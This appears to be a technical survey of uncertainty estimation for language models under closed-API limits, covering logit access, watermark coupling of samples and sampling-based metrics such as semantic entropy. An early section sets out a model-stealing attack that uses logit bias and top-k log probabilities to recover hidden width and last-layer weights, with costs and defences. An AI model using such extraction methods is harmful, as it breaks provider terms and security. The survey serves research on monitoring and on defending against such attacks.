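The last layer of a language model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden state is much shorter than the list of logits, with 4,096 numbers producing 32,000 logits in the smallest Llama model, for example. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the columns of W, so that model's lists can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions, whatever the prompts. In a toy model with a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, every list of logits would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space.

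An attacker can therefore find the size of the hidden state (its width) by collecting logits for many random prompts and counting the independent directions among them. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches the width, then stops. Rounding errors add tiny spurious directions, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop in size between the real directions and the spurious ones. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at almost exactly that number of directions. The method found the width to within one on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it found 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The same calculation also recovers W, except that its columns are mixed by an unknown square matrix.

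No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned all the logits, but some returned log probabilities for the top five tokens and let users add a number, called a logit bias, to the logit of any token they chose. A large bias pushes an improbable token into the top five. If the most probable token has a logit of 5 and another has −3, a bias of 10 raises the second to 7, and the two returned log probabilities differ by 2. Subtracting the bias gives −8, the true difference between the logits. Each request can reveal the relative logits of four tokens, since the token used for comparison takes the fifth place.

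With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five models that were available in January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Width of hidden state | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

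OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest defences such as removing the logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, adding noise to the logits, and refusing requests that combine a logit bias with log probabilities.

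The attack still works when an API hides log probabilities, as long as users can set a logit bias. They can adjust the bias until a different token becomes the model's top choice, which reveals the difference between the two logits. The best version of this method needed 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned log probabilities. All the attacks in the paper require a logit bias, so they would not work on an API that returned the top five log probabilities but did not let users set one. The attack is therefore a good reason not to offer the two features together, but a weaker reason to withhold log probabilities altogether.

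Someone who has extracted the last layer can also work backwards from an answer's logits to the hidden state that produced them, up to the same unknown mixing. A linear probe for uncertainty could in principle learn just as well from the mixed version. But recovering a hidden state of 2,048 numbers would take about as many logits, or more than 500 requests for a single token, which is far too slow for a monitor even if an API still allowed it.

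### Other reasons for withholding information

A competitor can also copy a model without extracting any weights, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Token probabilities help because they include the probabilities of alternative tokens at each step, while the text contains only the selected token. Providers may therefore withhold them partly to protect their investment, but this is an inference. Carlini and colleagues quote competition and safety as official explanations, but these come from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and concern the secrecy of the model's design. Carlini and colleagues also leave open whether attacks like theirs are a greater threat than distillation.

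There is more direct evidence about reasoning text, the working that many recent models write before they answer. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* gives "preventing misuse" as a reason for returning summaries of this text. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5 has labelled some refusals "reasoning_extraction" since June 2026. Anthropic applies the label when it blocks a request under the terms of service that restrict reverse engineering and duplicating model outputs. Protection against copying is thus a documented reason for guarding reasoning text, but not for withholding token probabilities.

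### What the main providers return

The table compares several closed models with an open model that users run themselves.

| Model | Token probabilities | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Claude models | No | Default values only | Summary at most |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | No | Adjustable | Summary at most |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off | Summary at most |
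| Gemini 3 models | No | Adjustable | Summary at most |
| Open model on the user's own hardware | All tokens | Adjustable | In full |

None of the closed models returns hidden states.

Anthropic's restrictions have the most detailed documentation. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, returns an error if a request changes temperature, top-p or top-k (which limits sampling to the k most probable tokens). Anthropic applied the same rule to Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June. In August it removed the three settings from the main request functions of its Python library.

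Anthropic also offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface ignores any logit bias and requests for log probabilities instead of returning an error. A monitor written for an OpenAI model could therefore run on Claude without its main signal, and its operator might not notice. The interface also returns only one answer per request.

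The release notes don't include a reason for fixing the sampling settings, but we can infer two possible ones. One is security, since Carlini and colleagues warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might also leak logits over many requests. The other is Anthropic's text watermark, which may be missing from the output of some older Claude models when users change these settings, although the watermark arrived several months after Opus 4.7.

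Repeated sampling still works because the temperature is fixed at 1 rather than 0. But users can no longer lower the temperature to get a nearly greedy answer for comparison, or tune it as Lamb and colleagues did.

Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, then switched to summaries with Claude 4. On its newest models, the reasoning field is empty unless the user asks for a summary. The reply also contains the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the user can send back to continue the conversation but cannot read. Anthropic says a different model writes the summary, so a metric that counts words such as "perhaps" in the summary would partly measure that model's style.

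Users cannot reliably get around this by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns that the model may decline such requests. This could affect monitors that ask a model to explain how it reached a confidence estimate, so asking only for the number is probably safer. Since September 2026 Anthropic has charged for these refusals even when they arrive before any output, saying that it measures few false positives in this category.

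An outsider can still see how long the reasoning is, because each reply since May 2026 has included the number of reasoning tokens. A monitor could record this number as a rough sign of difficulty. But the number also depends on the effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into a response, so it is comparable only between requests with the same setting.

Hidden reasoning also makes repeated sampling more expensive, because users pay for tokens they can't see. Claude Opus 5.5 always has reasoning available and costs $20 per million output tokens. If each of ten answers uses 1,000 reasoning tokens and 50 tokens of visible text, the ten answers cost 21 cents, including 20 cents for reasoning. Checking 10,000 actions this way would cost $2,100, plus the cost of the input.

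OpenAI's policy on token probabilities depends on whether the model reasons before answering. GPT-4o-mini, which does not, returned the token probabilities that Bakman and colleagues used. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5.2 supported log probabilities, temperature and top-p only with reasoning switched off. A monitor could then score the model's quick answers but not the more careful ones users would want for difficult tasks.

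Google added log probabilities for Gemini to its cloud platform, Vertex AI, in July 2025, but stopped returning them with the Gemini 3 models. Access can also depend on the interface. A reply to Jiri_Podivin in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* confirmed that Gemini did not support log probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. Because access varies between models and interfaces, operators should send a test request before assuming that GPT-6 or Gemini 4 offers the same access as its predecessor.

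Users of an open model avoid these restrictions only if they control the software that runs it. If a company hosts the model for them and returns only text, they have no more access than they would to a closed model.

### How a watermark can make separate answers agree

Even text-only metrics can fail if the provider watermarks the text. Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required AI providers that serve its market to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic says in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that it applies its watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to restrict it by region.

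Software normally draws a fresh random number to sample each token. With a watermark of this kind, it instead computes the number from a secret key and the few preceding tokens. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the text follows them more closely than it would by chance.

One common version, the Gumbel watermark, gives every candidate token a number u between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest u^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. This is the same as picking the token with the smallest −ln(u)/p. If u is uniformly random, −ln(u)/p is an exponential random variable with rate p, and the chance that a given token has the smallest value is exactly p. The watermark therefore leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, a property researchers call distortion-free.

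The problem appears when someone repeats a question. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4 as the capital of Australia, and the key assigns them 0.5 and 0.7. Their scores are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the software picks "Sydney", which has the higher score. It picks "Sydney" every time the key and preceding tokens are the same. Ten identical answers would suggest that the model is certain, even though it gives "Canberra" a higher probability.

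In *SOLO*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with the Gumbel watermark in vLLM, a widely used program for running open models. They turned on watermarking with its default settings, which compute each random choice from the previous four tokens. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, answered 600 quiz questions from TriviaQA and 600 mathematics problems from GSM8K ten times each at temperature 1. The researchers' confidence score was the vote share, the proportion of the ten answers that match the most common one.

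| Questions and answer format | Ten identical responses: no watermark | With watermark | AUROC of vote share: no watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answer | 36% | 99.9% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA, reasoning first | 2% | 88% | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| TriviaQA, JSON | 0% | 99% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| GSM8K | 0% | 8% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 0% | 23% | 0.91 | 0.76 |

On the short quiz answers, almost every question had a vote share of 100%, so the score no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. But the accuracy of the most common answer fell only from 57.1% to 54.7%, so a provider that tested only accuracy could easily miss this problem.

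Longer responses have more chances to diverge, because vLLM uses fresh randomness whenever the same four tokens occur again within a response. But if every response contains the same four or more tokens just before the answer, such as a JSON field name, vLLM makes the same random choice there even if the preceding reasoning differed. This explains why performance dropped so much on the two JSON formats. Adding a random string to each prompt, which users can do themselves, raised the AUROC only to 0.62 on short quiz answers and to 0.69 on JSON quiz answers.

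### How much information the repeated answers lose

Guo and colleagues also derived how much the coupling reduces the value of extra samples. Their formula assumes that a single token choice determines each answer. Let K be the number of answers, ρ the chance that two of them reach this choice with the same preceding tokens, and κ the chance that they then use the same random numbers. Two answers then share their random choice with probability ρκ, and the variance of the vote share for any given answer grows by a factor of

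1 + (K − 1)ρκ

With ten independent answers, ρκ is zero and the factor is 1. With one key and a fixed format, ρ and κ can both be 1, in which case the factor is 10 and the ten answers carry no more information than one.

vLLM also offers a watermark with two keys, which uses the second key for 10% of the choices by default. Two answers use the same key with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If ρ is 1, the variance factor for ten answers is 8.4, which makes them worth about 1.2 independent ones. An even split between the keys lowers κ to 0.5 and makes ten answers worth about 1.8. Paying for more samples would hardly help, because with κ at 0.5 even an unlimited number would be worth only two independent answers. In the experiment, the two-key watermark had an AUROC of 0.69 on short quiz answers with the default split and 0.76 with the even one, still below the 0.83 without a watermark.

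### Remedies and their costs

A provider can make the answers fully independent by using a different key for each one. The detector must then test every key, which creates more chances for a false alarm. To keep the false alarm rate at 1% with ten keys, the detector must raise its threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations, so it misses more watermarked text.

Another exact remedy is to record the token sequences already used in the request. When a second answer repeats one of these sequences, the software draws a fresh random number and leaves the next token without a watermark. Answers to the same question share many phrases, so only 53% of the tokens in one test carried the watermark.

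Guo and colleagues' method, SOLO, keeps this history but makes shared sequences rarer. It computes the random choice from the last two tokens and two it selects from earlier in the response. Two answers that use the same phrase but differ earlier can then both carry the watermark, which raised the share of watermarked tokens in the same test to 68%.

The table shows each method's effect on semantic entropy, averaged over five open models on TriviaQA. It also shows how often a detector recognized individual responses from Qwen2.5-7B to the mathematics problems in JSON format.

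| Watermark | Change in AUROC of semantic entropy | Responses detected at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, one key (vLLM default) | −0.278 | 51.6% |
| SynthID-Text | −0.092 | 42.1% |
| Different key for each answer | 0.000 | 33.1% |
| History of used sequences | 0.000 | 28.6% |
| SOLO | −0.002 | 37.1% |

The methods that preserve uncertainty estimates all make the watermark harder to detect, though SOLO does so the least. Providers therefore have little incentive to switch, since they need a detectable watermark and coupled answers harm their customers rather than them. SOLO's guarantee also covers only answers from the same request. Separate requests still share the provider's key, so SOLO would not protect a user whose API returns one answer at a time.

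### What is known about Claude

Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists this watermark for every current Claude model. Guo and colleagues measured SynthID-Text only on open models, using sequences of four tokens, and Anthropic's version may use different settings, so their results do not establish whether repeated answers from Claude are coupled.

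In theory, SynthID-Text should cause less coupling than the Gumbel watermark. In *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) distinguish watermarks that limit the change to the model's probabilities for each set of random numbers from those that limit it only on average. They prove that the most detectable watermarks of the second kind always produce the same text for a given prompt. The Gumbel watermark is of the second kind, while SynthID-Text limits the change for each set of random numbers, which tends to preserve more variety. The smaller loss of AUROC for SynthID-Text in the table is consistent with this, although 0.092 is still a large drop.

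Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect of watermarking on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. It also cites a Google DeepMind experiment in which users rated watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers about equally. But these tests measured text quality, which can be high in each answer even when the answers are coupled.

Anthropic also notes that the watermark has little to act on in factual passages, where only one word is correct. This holds when the model assigns nearly all its probability to that word. But when the probability is split between two names, the random number determines which one appears. Any coupling would therefore matter most on the questions where a monitor needs the answers to vary.

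Users could test for coupling on an older model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose watermark Anthropic says may be unreliable at temperatures other than the default. They could ask the same question 100 times at the default temperature of 1 and 100 times at 0.99. The model's probabilities would be almost identical at both temperatures, so much more repetition at 1 would suggest that the watermark couples the answers. Similar repetition at both temperatures would be harder to interpret, because the watermark might still be active at 0.99. Users can't run this test on newer Claude models, which reject a temperature of 0.99.

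## How is uncertainty measured from repeated answers?

When a model is guessing, it tends to give different answers each time someone asks the same question. Metrics that measure this disagreement need only text, so they can run on any open or closed model whose answers vary. *Generating with Confidence* describes the common procedure in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question K times at a temperature above zero.
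2. Compare the answers in pairs and give each pair a similarity score.
3. Combine the scores into one number that rises with disagreement.

Suppose a model answers "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" ten times. Seven answers name Olympia in different wordings, two give only "Greece", and one gives "Corinth". The question comes from *Generating with Confidence*, but the counts are hypothetical.

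The simplest way to compare two answers is by the words they share. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both answers. It needs very little computation, but it gives the contradictory answers "Zeus was patron of Olympia" and "Zeus was not patron of Olympia" a score of 0.83, because they share five of six distinct words. Most methods therefore compare meanings with an entailment model.

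### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups answers that have the same meaning and measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) counts two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough, because "Olympia, Greece" entails "Greece" but not the reverse. The entailment model also takes the question as input, because "Olympia" alone is not a statement and so entails nothing.

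The software takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If the two match in both directions, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. This takes fewer comparisons than checking every pair. In the Zeus example, it takes 11 comparisons instead of 45 if the answers arrive group by group.

The entropy formula is then

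SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the model gives an answer with meaning c, and the sum covers all meanings. The result is zero when every answer has the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94, but the entropy over meanings is only 0.33.

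Discrete semantic entropy estimates p(c) as the share of sampled answers in each group, so it needs only the text of the answers. For the Zeus example, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats.

The other version computes the probability of each sampled answer from its token probabilities, then adds up the answer probabilities within each group. To offset the effect of answer length, researchers often use the average log probability per token instead of the sum. A group's total can then exceed 1, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, divide each group's total by the sum over all groups. If two groups have totals of 1.2 and 0.4, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56.

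The formula in the 2023 paper instead averages −ln p(c) over the groups found, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. In the Paris example, it gives 1.20 instead of 0.33 once both meanings have appeared. The estimate as printed is biased, although Kuhn and colleagues describe it as unbiased. The 2024 formula weights each group by its probability, so results published as "semantic entropy" may come from different calculations.

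### Early results

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four open models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. With ten answers per question, semantic entropy on the largest model had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. On TriviaQA, the ten answers had 3.89 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA.

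Farquhar and colleagues published a larger test in *Nature*, which focused on confabulations. They define these as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct answer, "KRAS G12C", and sometimes "KRAS G12D". The definition excludes mistakes that a model learned in training and repeats consistently.

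The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets, covering quiz questions, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and simple mathematics. They drew ten answers per question at temperature 1 and grouped them with GPT-3.5. They then drew another answer at temperature 0.1 and checked whether the entropy of the first ten answers predicted whether this one was correct. The table shows averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

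| Method | Average AUROC | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, weighted by token probabilities | 0.790 | None |
| P(True) | 0.698 | Up to 20 in the prompt |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 | None |
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.687 | Training set |

The discrete version performed about as well as the weighted one, which is the most useful result for closed models. The probe became less accurate when its training questions came from a different dataset. But the training sets had only 400 questions each, so a probe with more labels might have done better.

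These figures come from models that are now several generations old. Farquhar and colleagues had to withhold the supporting passages from the questions because the models otherwise made too few mistakes to study. A current model may not give the same AUROC.

### Grouping errors

Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Some of the remaining cases have no clear solution. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the launch date of a television service, one answer gave "1998" and two gave "1 October 1998". The software put the year and the full date in separate groups and flagged a confabulation, although the answers were consistent and the answer key required only the year.

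The order of the answers can also change the entropy. Suppose the entailment model matches "October 1998" with both "1998" and "1 October 1998", but does not match those two with each other. If "October 1998" comes first, the other two join its group and the entropy is zero. If "1998" comes first and "October 1998" second, "1 October 1998" starts its own group and the entropy is 0.64.

Treating different answers as equivalent is more dangerous for a monitor than treating equivalent answers as different, because it hides disagreement that should raise an alarm. Software could make this mistake with "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D", which differ by one letter.

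### Measuring degrees of similarity

*Generating with Confidence* treats the answers as points in a network instead of sorting them into strict groups. The link between two answers has a weight from 0 (different) to 1 (equivalent), calculated by averaging the entailment probabilities in the two directions. These weights form a K × K matrix W. An answer's degree is the sum of its row in W, including 1 for its similarity to itself.

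The degree measure of uncertainty is

U = 1 − (sum of all entries in W) / K²

If similarity in the Zeus example is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the entries add up to 7² + 2² + 1² = 54, and the uncertainty is 1 − 54/100 = 0.46. Dividing an answer's degree by K also gives that answer its own confidence score, whereas semantic entropy gives only one score for the whole question. Here the confidence scores are 0.7 for each "Olympia" answer, 0.2 for each "Greece" answer and 0.1 for "Corinth".

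The eigenvalue measure estimates the number of different meanings. It computes the normalized graph Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix and D has the degrees on its diagonal, and then sums max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of L. When the groups are separate and the members of each group are identical, each group has one eigenvalue of 0 and all the other eigenvalues are 1. The sum then equals the number of groups, which is 3 for the Zeus example.

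| Sizes of the groups among ten answers | Discrete semantic entropy | Degree uncertainty | Eigenvalue count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 3 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 3 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 10 |

When answers fall into strict groups, the eigenvalue count doesn't depend on group size, so it is the same for a clear majority as for an almost even split. The network measures are more useful when answers partly overlap, as "Olympia" and "Greece" do. If the similarity between those two groups is 0.5 instead of 0, the degree uncertainty falls from 0.46 to 0.32 and the eigenvalue count from 3 to 2.24. Semantic entropy can only be 0.80, if the software separates the two groups, or 0.33, if it merges them.

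*Generating with Confidence* tested these measures on three open models and GPT-3.5, with 20 answers per question. An open model with 13 billion parameters answered 62% of all TriviaQA questions correctly, but about 90% of the half with the lowest degree uncertainty. The choice of similarity score mattered more than the choice of summary measure. Scores based on entailment worked better than scores that only checked whether answers contradicted each other. One model's answers about why a plague devastated Athens included "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". These do not contradict each other, so the contradiction-based score wrongly indicated low uncertainty. The study used 1,000 questions from each dataset to choose settings, so its versions of the measures partly depended on data.

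Kernel language entropy computes an entropy from the network of answers. As Wang and Zhang describe it, the method counts entailment as full similarity and a neutral relation as half. It then computes the matrix exp(−tL), where L here is the unnormalized Laplacian D − W. This matrix describes how heat would spread between the answers over a time t, moving faster along stronger links. The method rescales the matrix so that its diagonal adds up to 1, then computes the entropy −Σ μ ln μ from the eigenvalues μ of the rescaled matrix.

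The setting t determines how finely the method separates meanings. At t = 0 every answer counts as different, and the entropy of ten answers is 2.30. If the three groups in the Zeus example have no links between them, the entropy falls to 0.80 as t grows, which equals the discrete semantic entropy. But if even weak links connect the groups, a very large t merges them all and the entropy falls to zero. Without labels, an operator cannot directly tell which t predicts errors best.

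### Comparing only the final answers

Many tasks have short final answers that software can compare directly. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same question five times, extract the final answer from each response, and compute the entropy of those answers, which they call answer instability. This metric needs no entailment model, but it is not strictly task-agnostic because each kind of task needs a different extraction rule.

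Answer instability was tested on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0.7. Each model received 50 mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. The majority answer was wrong in 40 of the 421 cases where all five answers agreed (9.5%), and in 61 of the 99 cases where at least one answer differed (61.6%). Even a single disagreement was therefore a strong warning of error. However, answer instability cannot detect the 40 errors on which all five answers agreed, which were about two-fifths of all errors.

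The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By task, it was 0.66 on multiple choice, 0.68 on mathematics and 0.96 on constraint tasks. The 0.96 overstates how useful the score is, because the extraction rule for those tasks recorded whether each output met the constraint. A system that can check this automatically does not need an uncertainty score to determine whether the output is acceptable.

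Arana and colleagues found almost no difference between answer instability and semantic entropy. But they acknowledge that their version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact match. This makes the two metrics nearly identical, so grouping by meaning may still be necessary for free text.

They also report that accuracy and the share of questions answered did not change for any threshold up to 0.5. This is because, with only five answers, the smallest possible disagreement is a 4–1 split, which has an entropy of 0.5004, so every lower threshold accepts only unanimous answers. Raising the threshold to 0.6 added about 69 cases with a 4–1 split, and their reported accuracy figures imply that the majority was right in fewer than half of these.

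### Long answers

A model's biography of someone may contain ten true claims and one false one. If the model writes it again, the new version will probably include different facts in a different order. Two such texts rarely entail each other, so semantic entropy on whole texts would be high even for a model that knows its subject well.

SelfCheckGPT checks one sentence at a time. The language model writes a main answer and several other samples, and an entailment model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts each sentence of the main answer. A sentence's uncertainty is the average of these probabilities across the samples. If five samples contradict it with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, its uncertainty is 0.6.

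In the version that Wang and Zhang describe, the calculation drops the "neutral" probability and rescales the entailment and contradiction probabilities to add up to 1. This can create false alarms when a sample does not mention the fact. If the entailment model gives 0.02 for entailment, 0.95 for neutral and 0.03 for contradiction, the rescaled probability of contradiction is 0.6.

Other methods use smaller units or compare more of the samples. LUQ measures how strongly the other samples support each sentence, and a finer version first splits the text into separate facts. Another method builds a network that links each claim to the samples that support it. It gives higher confidence to claims near the center, since false claims tend to have fewer links.

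Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to biographies of 21 people that GPT-4 had written. They split the texts into 150 factual claims and, for each claim, had a language model write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the discrete semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. Each claim's score was the average entropy across its questions. The method had a higher AUROC than P(True) and than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. When the system withheld more than 20% of the claims, though, P(True) gave slightly better accuracy on the rest.

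This precision requires many more requests. A biography had about seven claims on average, so even one question per claim would add more than 20 answers, plus the requests to extract the claims and write the questions.

### Varying the question

A model's answer can depend on how a question is worded, which repeating the same question cannot reveal. Suppose a model always answers "Canberra" to "What is Australia's capital?" and always "Sydney" to "Which city is the capital of Australia?". Ten answers to either question would all agree, but asking both questions reveals the conflict. Wang and Zhang associate this sensitivity to wording with epistemic uncertainty, and variation between answers to the same prompt mostly with aleatoric uncertainty, though the division is only approximate.

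Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, give a mathematical argument for varying the input. They consider small random changes that leave the correct answer the same, so any resulting change in the model's output comes from a flaw in the model. If the correct answer is x and the model computes x + 0.5y, random changes to y with variance σ² produce an output variance of 0.25σ². The general result is that the output variance divided by σ² is approximately

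‖g‖² sin²θ

where g is the gradient of the model's output and θ is the angle between g and the gradient of the correct answer. The formula also shows a limit of the approach. A model that computes x + 3 is always wrong, but its gradient has the right direction, so θ is zero and the changes reveal nothing. A mistake that survives every rewording is as invisible to this approach as a repeated error is to resampling.

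SPUQ was an early method of this kind. It rewords the question, inserts meaningless tokens, changes the system message or varies the temperature. It then compares each new answer with the original one and averages the similarities, giving more weight to prompts that are closer to the original. If three reworded questions have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the original question, and their answers have similarities of 1, 1 and 0.2 to the original answer, the confidence is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1)/2.2 = 0.82. A different answer may be correct if a rewording changes the question's meaning, so the weights reduce the effect of such rewordings on the confidence.

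Inv-Entropy measures uncertainty by working backward from an answer to the questions that could have led to it. In the main experiment, a language model wrote nine paraphrases of each question, and the tested model answered all ten versions several times. The method builds one table of similarities between the questions and another between the answers, then scales each row to add up to 1. These rows define a random walk from one answer to a similar answer, then from that answer's question to a similar question. For each version i, the method finds the probability Pᵢ that a walk starting from answer i ends at question i. It then computes −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ and averages the result over random selections of one answer per version.

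If the similarity model rated all ten versions as identical in meaning, every Pᵢ would be 0.1 and the score would be 2.30, whatever the language model answered. The method therefore needs paraphrases that differ somewhat. This may partly explain why it worked better with a second procedure, which produced more varied questions by replacing or deleting keywords and recombining pieces of sentences.

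On GPT-3.5, Inv-Entropy had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.79 on five datasets, while semantic entropy ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. Repeated answers still helped, since using only one answer per version lowered the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.60 on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Kernel language entropy scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on all five datasets. Scores so consistently below 0.5 suggest a reversed sign or an unsuitable setting, so the comparison with other metrics deserves some caution.

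Song and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels. It measures the share of questions for which a metric rises with every increase in temperature. On TriviaQA, over four temperatures, Inv-Entropy did so for 19% of questions and semantic entropy for 4%. They attribute the difference to the few distinct values that semantic entropy can take, since a tie counts as a failure. The test measures how finely a metric responds to randomness, but a metric could pass it and still predict errors poorly.

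### Sample size and cost

Entropy computed from a few answers is too low on average. Grassberger explains in *Entropy Estimates from Insufficient Samplings* that random fluctuations make the observed frequencies less even than the true probabilities. For n answers and r possible meanings, the average shortfall is about (r − 1)/(2n) nats when n is large, according to *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026).

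If the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80, and the formula predicts an average estimate of 0.70 from ten answers. The exact average is 0.69. The average is too low partly because ten answers have a 35% chance of missing the rarest meaning. The underestimate is worse when there are many possible meanings. A model that chooses evenly among 100 answers has an entropy of 4.61, but ten samples can never give an estimate above 2.30.

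*SENECA* (2026), which proposes an entropy estimator for small samples, notes that no estimator can remove this bias in every case. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* estimates how many meanings the sample has missed and adjusts the entropy accordingly. This made the entropy estimates more accurate and better at detecting wrong answers. The same study found that two estimates of the number of meanings, including the eigenvalue count, outperformed many text-only metrics that are more complex. The bias harms rankings less than the entropy value itself, since a question with many possible answers usually still scores higher than one with few.

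Researchers have used small samples. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 answers were often sufficient, and *Generating with Confidence* found a large benefit from only three. Three answers are enough to tell agreement from disagreement, but too few to tell whether the model gives the same answer 70% or 95% of the time.

The main practical objection to sampling several answers is the added expense and delay. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package whose text-only sampling metrics work with any chat model but make responses slower and more expensive. Ten answers require about ten times as much output as one. An operator can reduce the delay by requesting them simultaneously, but this doesn't lower the price. Comparing the answers adds less expense and delay, because the entailment model used by Kuhn and colleagues has only 1.5 billion parameters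 and can compare two answers faster than their main model produced a single token.

A system can also use extra computation only for doubtful cases. Arana and colleagues asked models to reason step by step when their five answers disagreed, which raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%. Doing this for every question used 29% more tokens and reportedly raised accuracy to 100%. The 100% figure is hard to believe, since the models had previously answered only 60% to 82% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers acknowledge that the gain also reflects the general benefit of step-by-step reasoning.

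### Without control of the temperature

Kuhn and colleagues obtained the best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures gave too little variety, and higher ones made the answers less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and did not find their method particularly sensitive to the sampling settings. The fixed temperature of 1 on recent Claude models may therefore do little harm by itself, although neither study tested models like these. A watermark that makes the sampled answers depend on one another would be a more serious problem.

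Farquhar and colleagues drew a separate answer at a low temperature, but users of these models can instead return an answer from the largest group. The package by Bouchard and colleagues includes this option. Users can reword the question at any temperature, so Inv-Entropy and most of SPUQ's changes still work.

### Sampled frequencies and true probabilities

On an open model, researchers can check how closely the frequencies of repeated answers match the model's probabilities. Ye and colleagues did this for Qwen-72B on multiple-choice exam questions with six options. They sampled 50 answers to each question, counted how often each option appeared, and smoothed the frequencies so that none was zero. They then applied conformal prediction, with a target coverage of 90%, to either these estimates or the model's own probabilities.

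| Source of probabilities | Accuracy | Average size of answer set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sampled answers | 70.29% | 2.43 | 90.54% |
| Model's own probabilities | 73.55% | 2.33 | 93.34% |

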